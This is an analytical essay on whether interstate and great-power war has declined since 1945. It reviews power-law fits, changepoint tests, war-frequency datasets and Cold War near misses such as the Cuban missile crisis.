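Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the real record could have come from a process like this. He first checked Richardson's claims against the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list. The best-fitting power law, which covers the 51 deadliest, has an exponent of 1.53. To judge the fit, he generated artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve and measured how far each strayed from it. About 78% strayed further than the real wars did, so the real wars look like ordinary draws from a power law. The timing of the wars fits a constant rate less well. Only 13% of artificial sequences strayed further from a constant rate than the real sequence did, though that is still above the usual 5% cutoff.

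He then simulated alternative histories. Each kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 historical sizes. A size could come up more than once or not at all, so some histories had two wars as large as the Second World War and some had none. He used the same pool of sizes for every war, whatever its date, so any quiet period in a simulated history arose by chance.

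Clauset compared these histories with the real one by counting "large" wars, the deadliest quarter of all wars, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths. He dated wars by the year they began, so he starts the long peace in 1940.

| Wars that began in | Large wars | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Of the histories simulated without any trend, 11% contain a burst of ten or more large wars within 27 years, and 62% contain a quiet period like the real one, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years. The period of the world wars also seems to be the unusual one in the table, since large wars began almost as rarely in the nine decades before 1914 as in the six after 1940.

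The 62% is the chance of such a stretch anywhere in the 181 years, but the real one came just after the deadliest war on record. If 24 large wars fell at random across those 181 years, five or fewer would land in the last 64 only about 10% of the time. The 10% is the fairer figure if there was a reason to single out the years after the Second World War before anyone knew how they would turn out. The atomic bomb was one such reason, so the 62% probably makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was. Even so, most researchers would not treat a one-in-ten result as proof of a change.

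Clauset also put the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century, or about one every 161 years. Most of that estimate follows from the Second World War being one of 95 wars in the record. At one war every 1.91 years, there are about 52 wars a century, and if each has a 1 in 95 chance of being that deadly, the chance of at least one is 42%. Using the fitted power law instead gives about 37%, but the result falls from 55% to 23% as the exponent rises across its margin of error, from 1.46 to 1.60. At one such war every 161 years, the chance of going 81 years without one is 60%, so on this estimate the absence of a third world war needs no explanation.

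Finally, Clauset asked how long the quiet pattern would have to last before it counted as evidence of change. He extended the postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years into the future and compared it with many simulated futures in which the underlying risk of war had not changed. The date at which 95% of the simulations had more large wars than the extended pattern fell between 2103 and 2143, 100 to 140 years after the data end. Even with no large wars after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner, and there has already been at least one. The war between Russia and Ukraine exceeded the threshold for a large war more than three times over in 2025 alone. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset said that a richer model, with information on where wars were fought, by whom and why, might shorten the wait.

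The list of 95 wars may also be biased against finding a decline. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, note that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognized. It therefore omits wars in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and in China until 1884, after the Opium Wars. It also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars, the most violent years of the century. Adding the missing wars would make the early period in the table look worse and the drop after 1940 look larger. The researchers prefer a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Whether a break appears around 1950 depends partly on which list is used.

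### Two thousand years of conflicts

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudica's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against the Islamic State. The list includes civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin and Mao, and the death tolls count civilians as well as soldiers.

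They analyzed it with extreme value theory, which estimates how often very large events occur by studying only the largest ones on record. Above 25,000 deaths, the tail was so heavy that the estimated average size of a conflict was infinite. The die game has the same property. Each tenfold step up in size is a third as likely but ten times as deadly, so it adds more to the average than the step before, and the total grows without limit.

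An infinite average is impossible for wars, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore put in a ceiling, H, equal to the world population of 7.2 billion, and a floor, L, below which they ignored conflicts. They then converted each death toll y into a new number z with the formula

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The formula hardly changes the tolls of ordinary wars. With a small floor, a toll of 70 million becomes about 70.3 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes about 5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Because the transformed toll, z, has no upper limit, the standard tools for heavy tails apply to it. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail of z and converted the result back into real deaths. This gave a finite average that accounts for very large wars that have not yet happened.

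Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with all tolls scaled to the 2015 population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Depending on the cutoff, the shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. Cirillo and Taleb also removed up to a tenth of the conflicts at random 100,000 times, and the heavy tail persisted in more than 99% of the trials.

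They looked only at the years since 1500, where the records are better, and found that the timing of large conflicts was consistent with random arrival at a constant rate. Over the full two thousand years, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came on average every 93 years. At that rate, a sixty-year period would pass without one about half the time. They concluded that the data are not evidence for or against a change in the risk. But the average wait falls from 93 years to 35 if past deaths are scaled up to today's population, because scaling greatly increases the death tolls of many ancient wars. How unusual sixty quiet years are therefore depends on whether past deaths should be scaled, which the data cannot settle.

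Taleb also argued that any series starting with the Second World War will appear to fall, because the war after a record-breaking one is nearly always smaller. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, he fixed that war as the first event, drew the later ones at random from an unchanging process, and repeated this 100,000 times. The real decline since 1945 was about 156,000 deaths per conflict. The random histories typically varied by 404,000 in either direction, so the real decline was well within the range expected from chance.

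In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb quote the historian H. T. Buckle as an early example of the mistake they see in Pinker's work. Buckle wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and that Europe had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, which he called unparalleled, and he asked how much of the credit should go to moral improvement. His claim held up fairly well for another five decades, until the First World War. The peace he cited was about half as long as the present run without great-power war, but his confidence rested on the same kind of evidence. Cirillo and Taleb add that one enormous war is enough to prove that such wars can happen, while showing that they have become less likely takes centuries.

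### Spagat and Pinker reply

Pinker replied that his chapter on the long peace describes the past and does not forecast the future. Wars between great powers and between developed countries had fallen to unprecedented levels, and he thought this needed explaining whether or not it would last. He accepted that a statistical illusion was one possible explanation. Read this way, he and his critics agree that these wars became rarer but disagree about why. That disagreement also matters for the future, because he had argued that the trend was more than luck, and his book has persuaded many readers that the danger itself has fallen.

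Michael Spagat, the economist behind some of the work on decline, argues in *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017) that Cirillo and Taleb assumed a process without a trend, found that their tests did not reject it, and then treated this as evidence that there was no trend. His example is a coin that is fair for 500 tosses and gives 250 heads, then is damaged and gives 35 heads in the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses does not reject the idea that the coin was always fair, because the first 500 outweigh the rest. A test that compares the last 50 with the first 500 rejects it easily. Testing whether the risk of war changed in 1945 likewise requires comparing the years before with the years after.

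Clauset made such a comparison in an early draft and could not reject the hypothesis that the process before the war had continued after it. Spagat credits him with never presenting this as proof of no change, and notes that the same data are also consistent with a steady decline, because they look like one. Spagat also objects to the idea that one process could have governed war from Roman Britain to the nuclear age. In 2017 he complained that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data.

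His strongest argument is that a real change would take centuries to detect. In *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015), he imagines that in 1945 the rate of wars with more than 10 million deaths fell from one every 100 years to one every 500 years. He estimates that it would take hundreds of years to notice this from the timing and sizes of wars alone. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without such a war to reject the old rate. But even at the new rate, there is a 45% chance of at least one such war within 300 years, which would interrupt the quiet period. An 80% fall in the risk could therefore easily go unconfirmed for more than 300 years.

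Because of this difficulty, Cirillo and Taleb do not claim a decline, while Spagat looks to other evidence. He compares the long peace to a losing sports team that wins four games in a row after hiring a celebrated coach and several good players. The four wins alone prove little, but it would be foolish to ignore the coach when forecasting the next game. Considering only the timing and sizes of wars, he finds the evidence almost evenly balanced, leaning slightly toward a decline. The analogy is fair up to a point, but an explanation of what changed can be wrong, as Buckle's was.

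### Braumoeller's 150 years

Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) gives the best-known version of the waiting-time argument. The world would have to go just under 150 years without a systemic war, until around 2095, before we could reject his rate of two a century at the usual 5 percent significance level. Braumoeller also addressed the objection that wars result from decisions, not chance, by comparing war to a Coke machine that sometimes fails to deliver a drink. The machine is entirely mechanical, but its failures look random to someone who can see only the output.

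The wait is so long because systemic wars are so rare. It is much shorter when the same test is applied to the more common great-power wars on Levy's list. It takes about 21 years without such a war to reject the 14% yearly rate of 1495 to 1945, and about 49 years to reject the 6% rate of 1816 to 1945. The 73 years since the Korean War exceed both, so the argument for waiting applies mainly to world wars.

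Braumoeller looked beyond the world wars. He counted how often states used force against each other and divided this by the number of pairs that could plausibly fight. This number excludes pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, which are too small and too far apart to have any reason to fight. According to the Mershon Center, he found essentially no change in the rate over two centuries. He argued that states risk a larger war each time they use force, so a steady rate suggests a steady willingness to take that risk.

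Bear Braumoeller was most frightened by how easily wars grow. In Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. Assuming 50 wars a century, he estimated a 13% chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He said that leaders who dislike losing make a series of decisions that are each reasonable at the time but can add up to a catastrophe none of them intended.

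In a review of the book, Spagat accepts that the rate at which wars begin has not fallen steadily since 1816, but calls the case for unchanged war sizes "weak and confused". Braumoeller tested whether the slope of the power law was the same before and after the Second World War, and could not reject that it was. The slope measures only how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases. Two periods could have the same slope even if wars in one were uniformly ten times smaller. Spagat says that Braumoeller assumed there were no such differences and then projected the curve far beyond the largest war on record. The 13% figure depends on that projection, since a war with 70 million battle deaths would be more than four times as large as any in the data.

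Reiter agreed with the book on how often wars begin but was less pessimistic, arguing that mediation, trade, deterrence and international institutions had been getting better at preventing war between states. He observed in 2020 that, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, which had not happened since before Napoleon. Two years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion shows how little a quiet stretch can reveal about the years just after it, though it does not prove Reiter wrong about what helps prevent war.

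### How a small war becomes a large one

A power law describes the sizes of wars but doesn't explain them. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. A war could become large by starting large, lasting a long time or growing more intense, and they used yearly death counts for conflicts from 1946 to 2008 to find out which of these matters most. For each year of each war, they divided the next year's battle deaths by the current year's, so a result of 2 means that deaths doubled.

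Fighting was about as likely to intensify as to ease. Each additional year of war carried about a 10% chance that deaths would at least double and a 1% chance that they would grow tenfold or more. This was unexpected, because a standard theory holds that fighting reveals which side is stronger and so pushes both toward a settlement. Civil wars did tend to ease once they passed about 500 deaths a year, but wars between states did not, however large they became. States can expand a war by taxing and conscripting, and their allies can join in.

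The team then simulated wars with and without these yearly changes. Multiplying a war's first-year deaths by its length produced too few large wars between states. Letting the intensity change at random produced sizes close to those of the 95 real wars since 1823. This amounts to an empirical version of the die game, in which a war that has already grown is as likely as any other to grow again.

The evidence on wars between states is thinner than the match suggests. The researchers had 1,415 yearly changes from civil wars but only 97 from 18 wars between states. They could not reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of war escalate alike, so they used the civil-war figures for wars between states. Spagat has elsewhere criticized assuming a hypothesis is true because it could not be rejected. To get the closest match, the researchers also had to start wars between states at 20 times the size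 of civil wars and let the intensity change twice a year, and they report that other settings work too. The results make escalation a plausible cause of the heavy tail but don't show that these particular numbers are right.

The data have a more basic gap for great-power war. Apart from Korea, and perhaps Vietnam, no war from 1946 to 2008 had great powers fighting on both sides. The yearly changes measure how much deadlier a war becomes for the states already in it, not how likely a second great power is to join. Clauset and colleagues mention that alliances can draw one in, as in 1914, and suggest that the West may have avoided a dramatic Russian escalation in Ukraine by increasing its aid slowly. If great powers have become much more careful about entering each other's wars, that most dangerous step could have become rarer while escalation within wars stayed as common as ever.

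### How large a change the record allows

Clauset's own count of large wars is consistent with a more dramatic change after 1945 than he allowed. He counted 19 in the 117 years to 1939 and five in the next 64, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in their rate from a fall of about 86% to a rise of about a third. That range includes both no change and a sevenfold drop, which most people would call dramatic. He tested only whether chance could explain the record, and a large and lasting improvement would explain it somewhat better.

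Although the record is too short to reject a constant risk of war, it is more informative about extreme claims. Five large interstate wars began between 1945 and 2003, which rules out the claim that such wars became nearly impossible after 1945. But only one or two of the wars since 1945 could count as great-power wars, so the record does not rule out the end of great-power wars.

The test also covers the whole world at once, and Clauset says this may hide a change. Europe's powers became much more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and he suggests that these shifts may have "statistically balanced the books". The risk of great-power war could therefore have fallen a lot without changing the worldwide total noticeably. Clauset also told Pacific Standard that nuclear weapons have evidently changed neither how often wars begin nor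 how large they become, but this likewise applies to wars between states in general. Nuclear weapons would be expected to mostly affect the few pairs of states that have them, and those pairs account for almost none of the 95 wars in the data.

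## Tests for a break in the data, and why they disagree

Clauset's simulation showed that an unchanging process could have produced the record of wars between states. Other researchers have searched similar records for the date when the process most probably changed, called a changepoint. Three teams reported a change around 1950. But they did not all test the same thing, and their evidence is much stronger for ordinary wars than for enormous wars between great powers.

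### How a changepoint test works

*Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) gives the example of a firm that checks the quality of an airplane part after each flight. At some point the part breaks and the readings get worse. The firm looks at the data once a week and wants to know after which flight the part broke.

The usual way to estimate a changepoint is to try every possible one. For each flight, the firm fits one pattern to the readings up to that flight and another to the readings after it, then measures the misfit. The flight that gives the smallest misfit is the best estimate of the changepoint. For wars, the readings can be death tolls in date order, or the number of wars that began each year.

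Two patterns always fit at least as well as one, and ten fit better still, even if nothing changed. A search that allows several breaks therefore adds a penalty for each one and picks the set of breaks with the lowest total:

total = misfit of all the segments + penalty × number of breaks

The penalty for adding a break has to be high enough that the search doesn't find breaks in pure noise, but low enough that it doesn't miss real changes. Choosing it is harder than usual with war data, because war sizes have a heavy tail and a single enormous war can look like the start of a new era.

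A search for the best break date will find one in any series, even a series of tosses of the same coin. The best break is evidence of a change only if it improves the fit by more than the best break in an unchanging series usually does. It also matters which other dates fit nearly as well, and in war data there are often many.

### 1965 or 1950

In response to a lecture Clauset gave in Oslo in January 2018, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort searched the same data for a changepoint and described the search on a University of Oslo blog. He took the 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset's cutoff for the power law, and allowed the exponent to change once. He half expected the best-fitting date for the change to be 1945, but it was 7 February 1965, the day of an attack on Camp Holloway, an American base in Vietnam.

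The exponent was 1.45 before 1965 and 1.93 after. Wars at least ten times as deadly were 2.8 times as rare in the earlier period and 8.5 times as rare in the later one. About 11% of wars above the cutoff would reach a million battle deaths under the first exponent, and about 1% would under the second. Wars on Hjort's list were slightly more frequent after the break, however, with 37 in the 142 years before it and 14 in the 38 years after.

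Hjort gave the difference a p-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large seven times in a thousand. The averages and group sizes he reports imply a figure closer to 0.018. Both figures are too low because they treat 1965 as a date chosen in advance, when Hjort picked it because the periods before and after it differed most. He also ran two tests that do not fix a date beforehand. A general test did not reject a constant process, and a version tuned to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. He added that a high-confidence set of dates for the break would have to be very wide. In *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, his colleague Céline Cunen said that the date was not "bomb-proof" because the margin of error was slightly too large.

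In their published study, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen modeled the sizes of all 95 wars on the Correlates of War list instead of only the 51 largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely changepoint. Including the smaller wars from the same list moved their best estimate by 15 years.

Modeling every war requires a curve that fits small wars as well as large ones. In a later set of slides, Hjort (2023), in *War, Peace .. and the Long Peace*, gives one such curve, in which the chance that a war kills no more than z soldiers is

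[ x / (1 + x) ]^α, where x = ((z − 1,000)/μ)^θ

Here μ sets the typical size, θ sets how heavy the tail is, and α adjusts the shape among smaller wars. For very large wars the curve becomes a power law, so it agrees with Richardson's law where that law applies.

In *Wars and Whales*, a doctoral thesis that includes an early version of the study, Cunen (2018) explains how the team measured its uncertainty about the year of the break. For each candidate year, they fitted one curve to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, and recorded how much worse the fit was than at the best-fitting year. They then generated many artificial series with a break at the candidate year and checked how often the gap in fit was at least as large. If it often was, they could not rule that year out.

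Cunen reports that this procedure left considerable uncertainty about 1950, with 1965 still a candidate. The team was more confident that wars had become smaller. They compared the 75th percentile, the size that three-quarters of wars fall below, before and after the break, and found a significant drop. Hjort's 2023 update, with 97 wars, gives a p-value of 0.022 for this drop and no significant change in the median. So the detectable change is among fairly large wars. On Clauset's list, the top quarter starts at 26,625 battle deaths, far fewer than in a world war.

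The method also assumes exactly one break, so it rules out gradual change and gives a date even if there was no break. Cunen acknowledges the second problem, and writes that the team should perhaps have tested the whole series for any change before looking for a date. Clauset's result is compatible with the team's, because with only 95 wars, the data fit both one break and no change fairly well.

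### Breaks on both sides of the world wars

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for breaks without assuming that there was only one or that war sizes followed a particular curve. Their method compares the observed distribution of war sizes in neighboring segments of the data, giving extra weight to the largest wars. It uses the order in which wars began but ignores the gaps between them, so it can detect a change in how large wars are but not in how often they start.

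They first tested the available methods on artificial data. In each of 1,000 trials, they generated 600 wars whose exponent changed halfway through from 2.05 to 2.55, a change about as large as the one Hjort reported. Most methods found the wrong number of breaks, and some found more than fifty. Even the best method placed only about a third of its breaks within eight wars, or roughly three years, of the true one. A date like 1946 from such a method is therefore approximate.

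Two ways of setting the penalty did best. One, mBIC, is a fixed formula. The other, CROPS, tries a range of penalties to find the point at which further breaks stop improving the fit much. But when the artificial series had no break, CROPS found three or more in about 64% of trials, and mBIC found at least one in about 45%. The researchers therefore had most confidence in breaks that both settings found. That is sensible, but the two settings use the same data and the same measure of misfit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

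They then searched the full Correlates of War collection and a revised version of it compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, both of which include civil wars as well as wars between states. They ran each search on battle deaths and again on battle deaths divided by world population.

| List | Breaks in battle deaths | Breaks in deaths per head |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, all types of war | 1913, 1946 | 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956, 1994 |
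| Gleditsch | 1912, 1936, 1946, 1994 | 1840, 1936, 1946, 1994 |

The two settings disagreed on some of the dates in the table, and on all of them for raw deaths on Gleditsch's list. Even so, the researchers judged that the results for raw deaths would be extremely unlikely without some real change. The firmest results are 1913 and 1946 in the first row. When the researchers simulated data with breaks at those dates, the search placed them at about 1910–16 and 1944–50.

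These breaks mark the beginning and end of an exceptionally violent period, which Fagan and colleagues call the "great violence." They took the contrast between this period and the years after it as support for the long peace. The 1946 break shows that later wars were smaller than those of 1913 to 1946. Because the search compares each period only with its neighbors, it does not show whether they were also smaller than those of the nineteenth century. Someone who believed that the world wars interrupted a normal pattern, which then resumed, would expect the same two breaks.

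A preprint of the same study, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), gave more precise dates a year earlier. Its abstract named the 1830s, about 1910, about 1950 and 1994, while the published abstract gives only broad periods, such as the early to mid-twentieth century. Between the two versions, the researchers added checks on what happens when they merge neighboring wars, divide deaths by population, or simulate data from the fitted result. The main findings held, and the broader periods better reflect how precisely researchers can date the changes.

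### How often wars begin

Spagat, Brennen Fagan and colleagues tested the frequency of wars using Project Mars, their preferred list of 252 conventional wars, each with at least about 500 battlefield deaths. They split the list at the end of 1950, rather than searching for a break date, and calculated how many wars would have occurred from 1951 to 2011 at the earlier rate.

From 1800 to 1950, 203 wars began in 151 years, or 1.34 a year. At that rate, 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The chance of so few under a Poisson process with an unchanged rate is less than 1 in 10,000. The median war on the list killed 4,178 soldiers by the lower of two estimates. About 40 wars above that size were expected and 28 began, for a p-value slightly above 0.03. The paper states in one passage that the predicted numbers are lower than the actual ones at nearly every size, but its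 own figures show the reverse.

Both p-values are calculated as if the rate before 1950 were known exactly, but it is an estimate from a limited number of wars. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the p-value for above-median wars from about 3% to about 6%. The p-value for all wars stays below 0.1%, so the fall in their frequency is hard to dismiss as chance.

It is less clear that the fall happened in 1950. Wars began at a rate of 1.5 a year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.80 after that, so most of the decline came before 1950. A break at 1900 makes the record about seven times as probable as a break at 1950 does. Adding a break at 1950 to the one at 1900 makes the record only 2.3 times as probable, which is too small an improvement to justify the second break under any of the usual penalties for added complexity. The researchers also report only weak evidence of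 a slowdown after 1950 when they compare the later rate with the rate for 1900 to 1950 alone (p = 0.07).

The researchers also did a Bayesian analysis, starting with a prior centered on the rate before 1950 and updating it with the 49 wars that followed. They drew rates at random from both the prior and the posterior, and the posterior rate was lower in 91% of draws. When they centered the prior on the rate from 1900 to 1950 instead, this fell to 79%. For wars above about 30,000 deaths, the results were ambiguous and sometimes leaned against a decline.

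The largest wars matter most for the risk of great-power war, but Project Mars lists only 14 wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed. Three began before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950 and four after 1950. The number expected after 1950 depends on which earlier years are used to estimate the rate.

| Years that set the rate | Wars above 100,000 killed | Predicted for 1951–2011 | Actual | Chance of four or fewer |
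|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1950 | 10 in 151 years | 4.0 | 4 | 62% |
| 1800–1899 | 3 in 100 years | 1.8 | 4 | 96% |
| 1900–1950 | 7 in 51 years | 8.4 | 4 | 8% |

The number of very large wars after 1950 is almost exactly what the rate of the previous century and a half would predict, and about twice what the nineteenth-century rate would. It is low only compared with the era of the world wars, and even then the 8% chance of seeing so few rises to about 18% after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate. The war between Russia and Ukraine has since added at least one more. The rate of 1800 to 1950 would predict five such wars from 1951 to 2026, and at least five have begun. Ordinary wars have therefore clearly declined, but a decline in the largest wars is not established.

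### What the tests could have detected

A decline in war may be real even if a test fails to detect it. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size if that change happened. Spagat and colleagues calculated that their own method had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the frequency of wars above the median size.

Wars above the median size began at an average of 0.59 a year over the whole period, so a 61-year stretch should contain about 36. That number varies by chance, and the test rejects an unchanged rate only if 24 or fewer wars occur. If the rate had fallen by 30%, the expected number would be about 25. Even then, 24 or fewer wars would occur only 46% of the time, so the test would miss the decline more than half the time.

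For the largest wars the power is far lower. With four wars predicted, only a count of zero would be low enough to reject an unchanged rate under the same rule. If the rate had halved, the chance of a count of zero would be only 13%, so the test would probably miss a historic reduction in risk. The four wars that occurred are therefore not strong evidence that the risk stayed the same, though they do not suggest that it fell.

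The method detects a change more easily when the change is bigger or the wars are more common. It would probably detect a 40% or 50% fall in the rate of war, even for wars much rarer than above-median wars. It would probably miss a 10% or 20% fall, even with 1.5 wars a year.

### Which wars and which deaths

The choice of war list can reverse the result. Wars began almost twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950 on the Project Mars list, but half as often on the Correlates of War list of wars between states. Most of the difference comes from colonial wars that the Correlates of War list leaves out because of its rule about British or French recognition. Of the 20 deadliest wars on Project Mars but not on the other list, half are from the nineteenth century and only three began after 1950.

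The same rule leaves out the American, Spanish, Chinese and Russian civil wars, which the Correlates of War project keeps in a separate collection. Levy counts the Russian Civil War as a great-power war. Project Mars also has more careful death estimates. Spagat and colleagues note that the Correlates of War figure for the Iran-Iraq war is at least double what it should be, which makes it the third-deadliest war on that list and the recent period look worse.

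Project Mars is the better list for measuring war in general, but it is not obviously better for great-power war. Many of the nineteenth-century wars it adds were conquests, in which a great power attacked a much weaker opponent. Such wars stopped happening partly because the empires ended. That is a real decline in war, but it is weak evidence that great powers became more careful with each other.

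Dividing deaths by world population has an even larger effect. On the population figures Hjort used, a war in 2010 had to kill about 547,000 soldiers to match, per head, one that killed 100,000 in 1850. Spagat and colleagues could reject an unchanged rate of wars at every threshold up to about 2.7 deaths per 100,000 people, or more than 200,000 deaths at today's population. With raw deaths, they could reject it only up to a threshold of a few thousand.

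A simpler test by van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, also gave different results for raw deaths and deaths per head. He used Gleditsch's list of 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. For each year from 1859 to 1970, he compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after that year, and estimated the probability that the share had fallen. Using raw deaths, the average probability never rose above 0.37. Using deaths per head, it passed 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, and the most likely date was 1947.

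Fagan and colleagues found in simulations that a sharp change in population near a real changepoint could hide it or make a false one appear elsewhere. They think the 1956 break in their table probably reflects fast population growth in the 1950s.

Raw counts of wars and counts adjusted for population each assume something about how population affects the number of wars. Richardson expected that if people's tendency to fight stayed the same, the number of wars would grow more slowly than population, in proportion to population raised to the power 0.57. By that rule, population growth from 1850 to 2010 should have made wars about 2.6 times as frequent. He saw a slight decrease in war up to 1949, and called it "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that humanity had become less warlike. His reasoning does not carry over to great-power war, because the number of great powers has not grown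 with the world's population. Raw counts are therefore the better guide to great-power war, and they give weaker evidence of decline.

Better medical care also makes death counts harder to compare over time. Fazal and a co-author argue that modern armies save many soldiers who would once have died, so a war of the same intensity now produces fewer deaths and may fall below the threshold for inclusion in the data. In Clauset's fit, if better care halved the deaths in every war and nothing else changed, the number of wars above any given size would fall by about 31%. The shortfall in above-median wars after 1950 was 29%. Care has probably improved less in poorer countries, which have fought most of the recent wars, so medicine is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

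Spagat and colleagues reply that the lives saved by better medicine are part of the decline. Medicine also explains much of the fall in deaths in childbirth, and nobody calls that fall an illusion. This is a good answer about how much harm wars do, but not about how willing governments are to fight, because losing fewer soldiers does not make a government more peaceful. Spagat and colleagues also point out that counts of battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. Including those deaths would make the decline in harm look larger.

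### A break date chosen after the fact

Fagan and colleagues warn that researchers who look for a changepoint to support a hypothesis risk biasing the result. Hjort's search shows that the same bias can arise without a hypothesis. The p-value for 1965 was low when he tested that date alone, but much less impressive when he allowed for having searched for it.

Spagat and colleagues fixed 1950 as their date in advance, but they knew that earlier studies had found a break there. Those studies used lists that share many wars with Project Mars, so testing 1950 on Project Mars partly repeats the earlier result. A date drawn from another source would make a better test, and the researchers also give a historical reason for 1950. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War was the turning point of the early Cold War, and several historians agree. Spagat and colleagues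 infer that the great powers learned from the war to limit their fighting and to avoid bold attempts to overturn the status quo.

That interpretation is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is ambiguous. Most of the changes that Jervis traced to the Korean War were high military spending, large armies in Europe and American commitments all over the world. If wars had become more frequent after 1950, the same changes could have explained that just as well.

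The result also depends on the exact boundary between the periods. The researchers date wars by the year they began, so the Korean War, with at least 544,000 battle deaths, falls in the last year of the earlier period. If the boundary moves back one year, there are six wars with more than 100,000 deaths from 1900 to 1949 and five from 1950 to 2011. The chance of so few in the later period, if the earlier rate had continued, rises from 8% to 25%. A break at the end of 1950 also puts the Korean War, the only war since 1945 in which great powers arguably fought each other, in the more violent period.

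## The case that the peace owed much to luck

People who think the peace owed much to luck object that a list of wars leaves out useful evidence, because a crisis that almost led to war looks the same on it as a year of calm. Near misses, which are crises or accidents that could have led to war or nuclear use but did not, may show how easily a war could have begun even in a period without one.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman argues that crises between nuclear powers during the long peace are like the tire failures that preceded the Concorde crash of July 2000. The supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash before then, so by that measure it looked like the safest plane. But its tires had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tire hit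 debris and burst, rupturing a tank, and the fuel caught fire. Someone who had counted burst tires instead of crashes could have seen the danger.

### The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane flying over the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American F-102s left Alaska to escort it home. Because of the alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and the only remaining control on their use was the discipline of each pilot, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2.

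About an hour after that plane got lost, a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy decided not to attack.

The same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, recalled in a 2002 book that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In the best-known version, another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, then talked him out of using it.

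Historians dispute this story. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls Orlov's description of the order controversial. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites another account in which Arkhipov helped calm the captain but the submarine never came close to firing.

Arkhipov described a different danger in a 1997 talk in Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published in translation as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. After B-59 surfaced, an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov said the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive and, once underwater, would not have stopped to ask whether the planes had been firing at the submarine or around it. The archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation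 that the captain could have used the torpedo. The evidence therefore supports the view that the danger on board was real, but the account of the order to ready the torpedo comes mainly from Orlov's memory.

Another danger is better documented. Most of Kennedy's advisers first favored air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba followed by an invasion, and his staff drafted a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. None of them knew that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, a fact that became public only in 1992. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later said that the troops would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an invasion force.

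The participants' estimates of the risk differ widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, recalled thinking there was no real risk of one. The peaceful outcome does little to settle the disagreement. Peace was about twice as probable on Bundy's estimate as on even odds, so the outcome should only about double the odds that his estimate, rather than even odds, was right. Bundy's estimate would need revising if he made it without knowing about the battlefield weapons or the torpedo.

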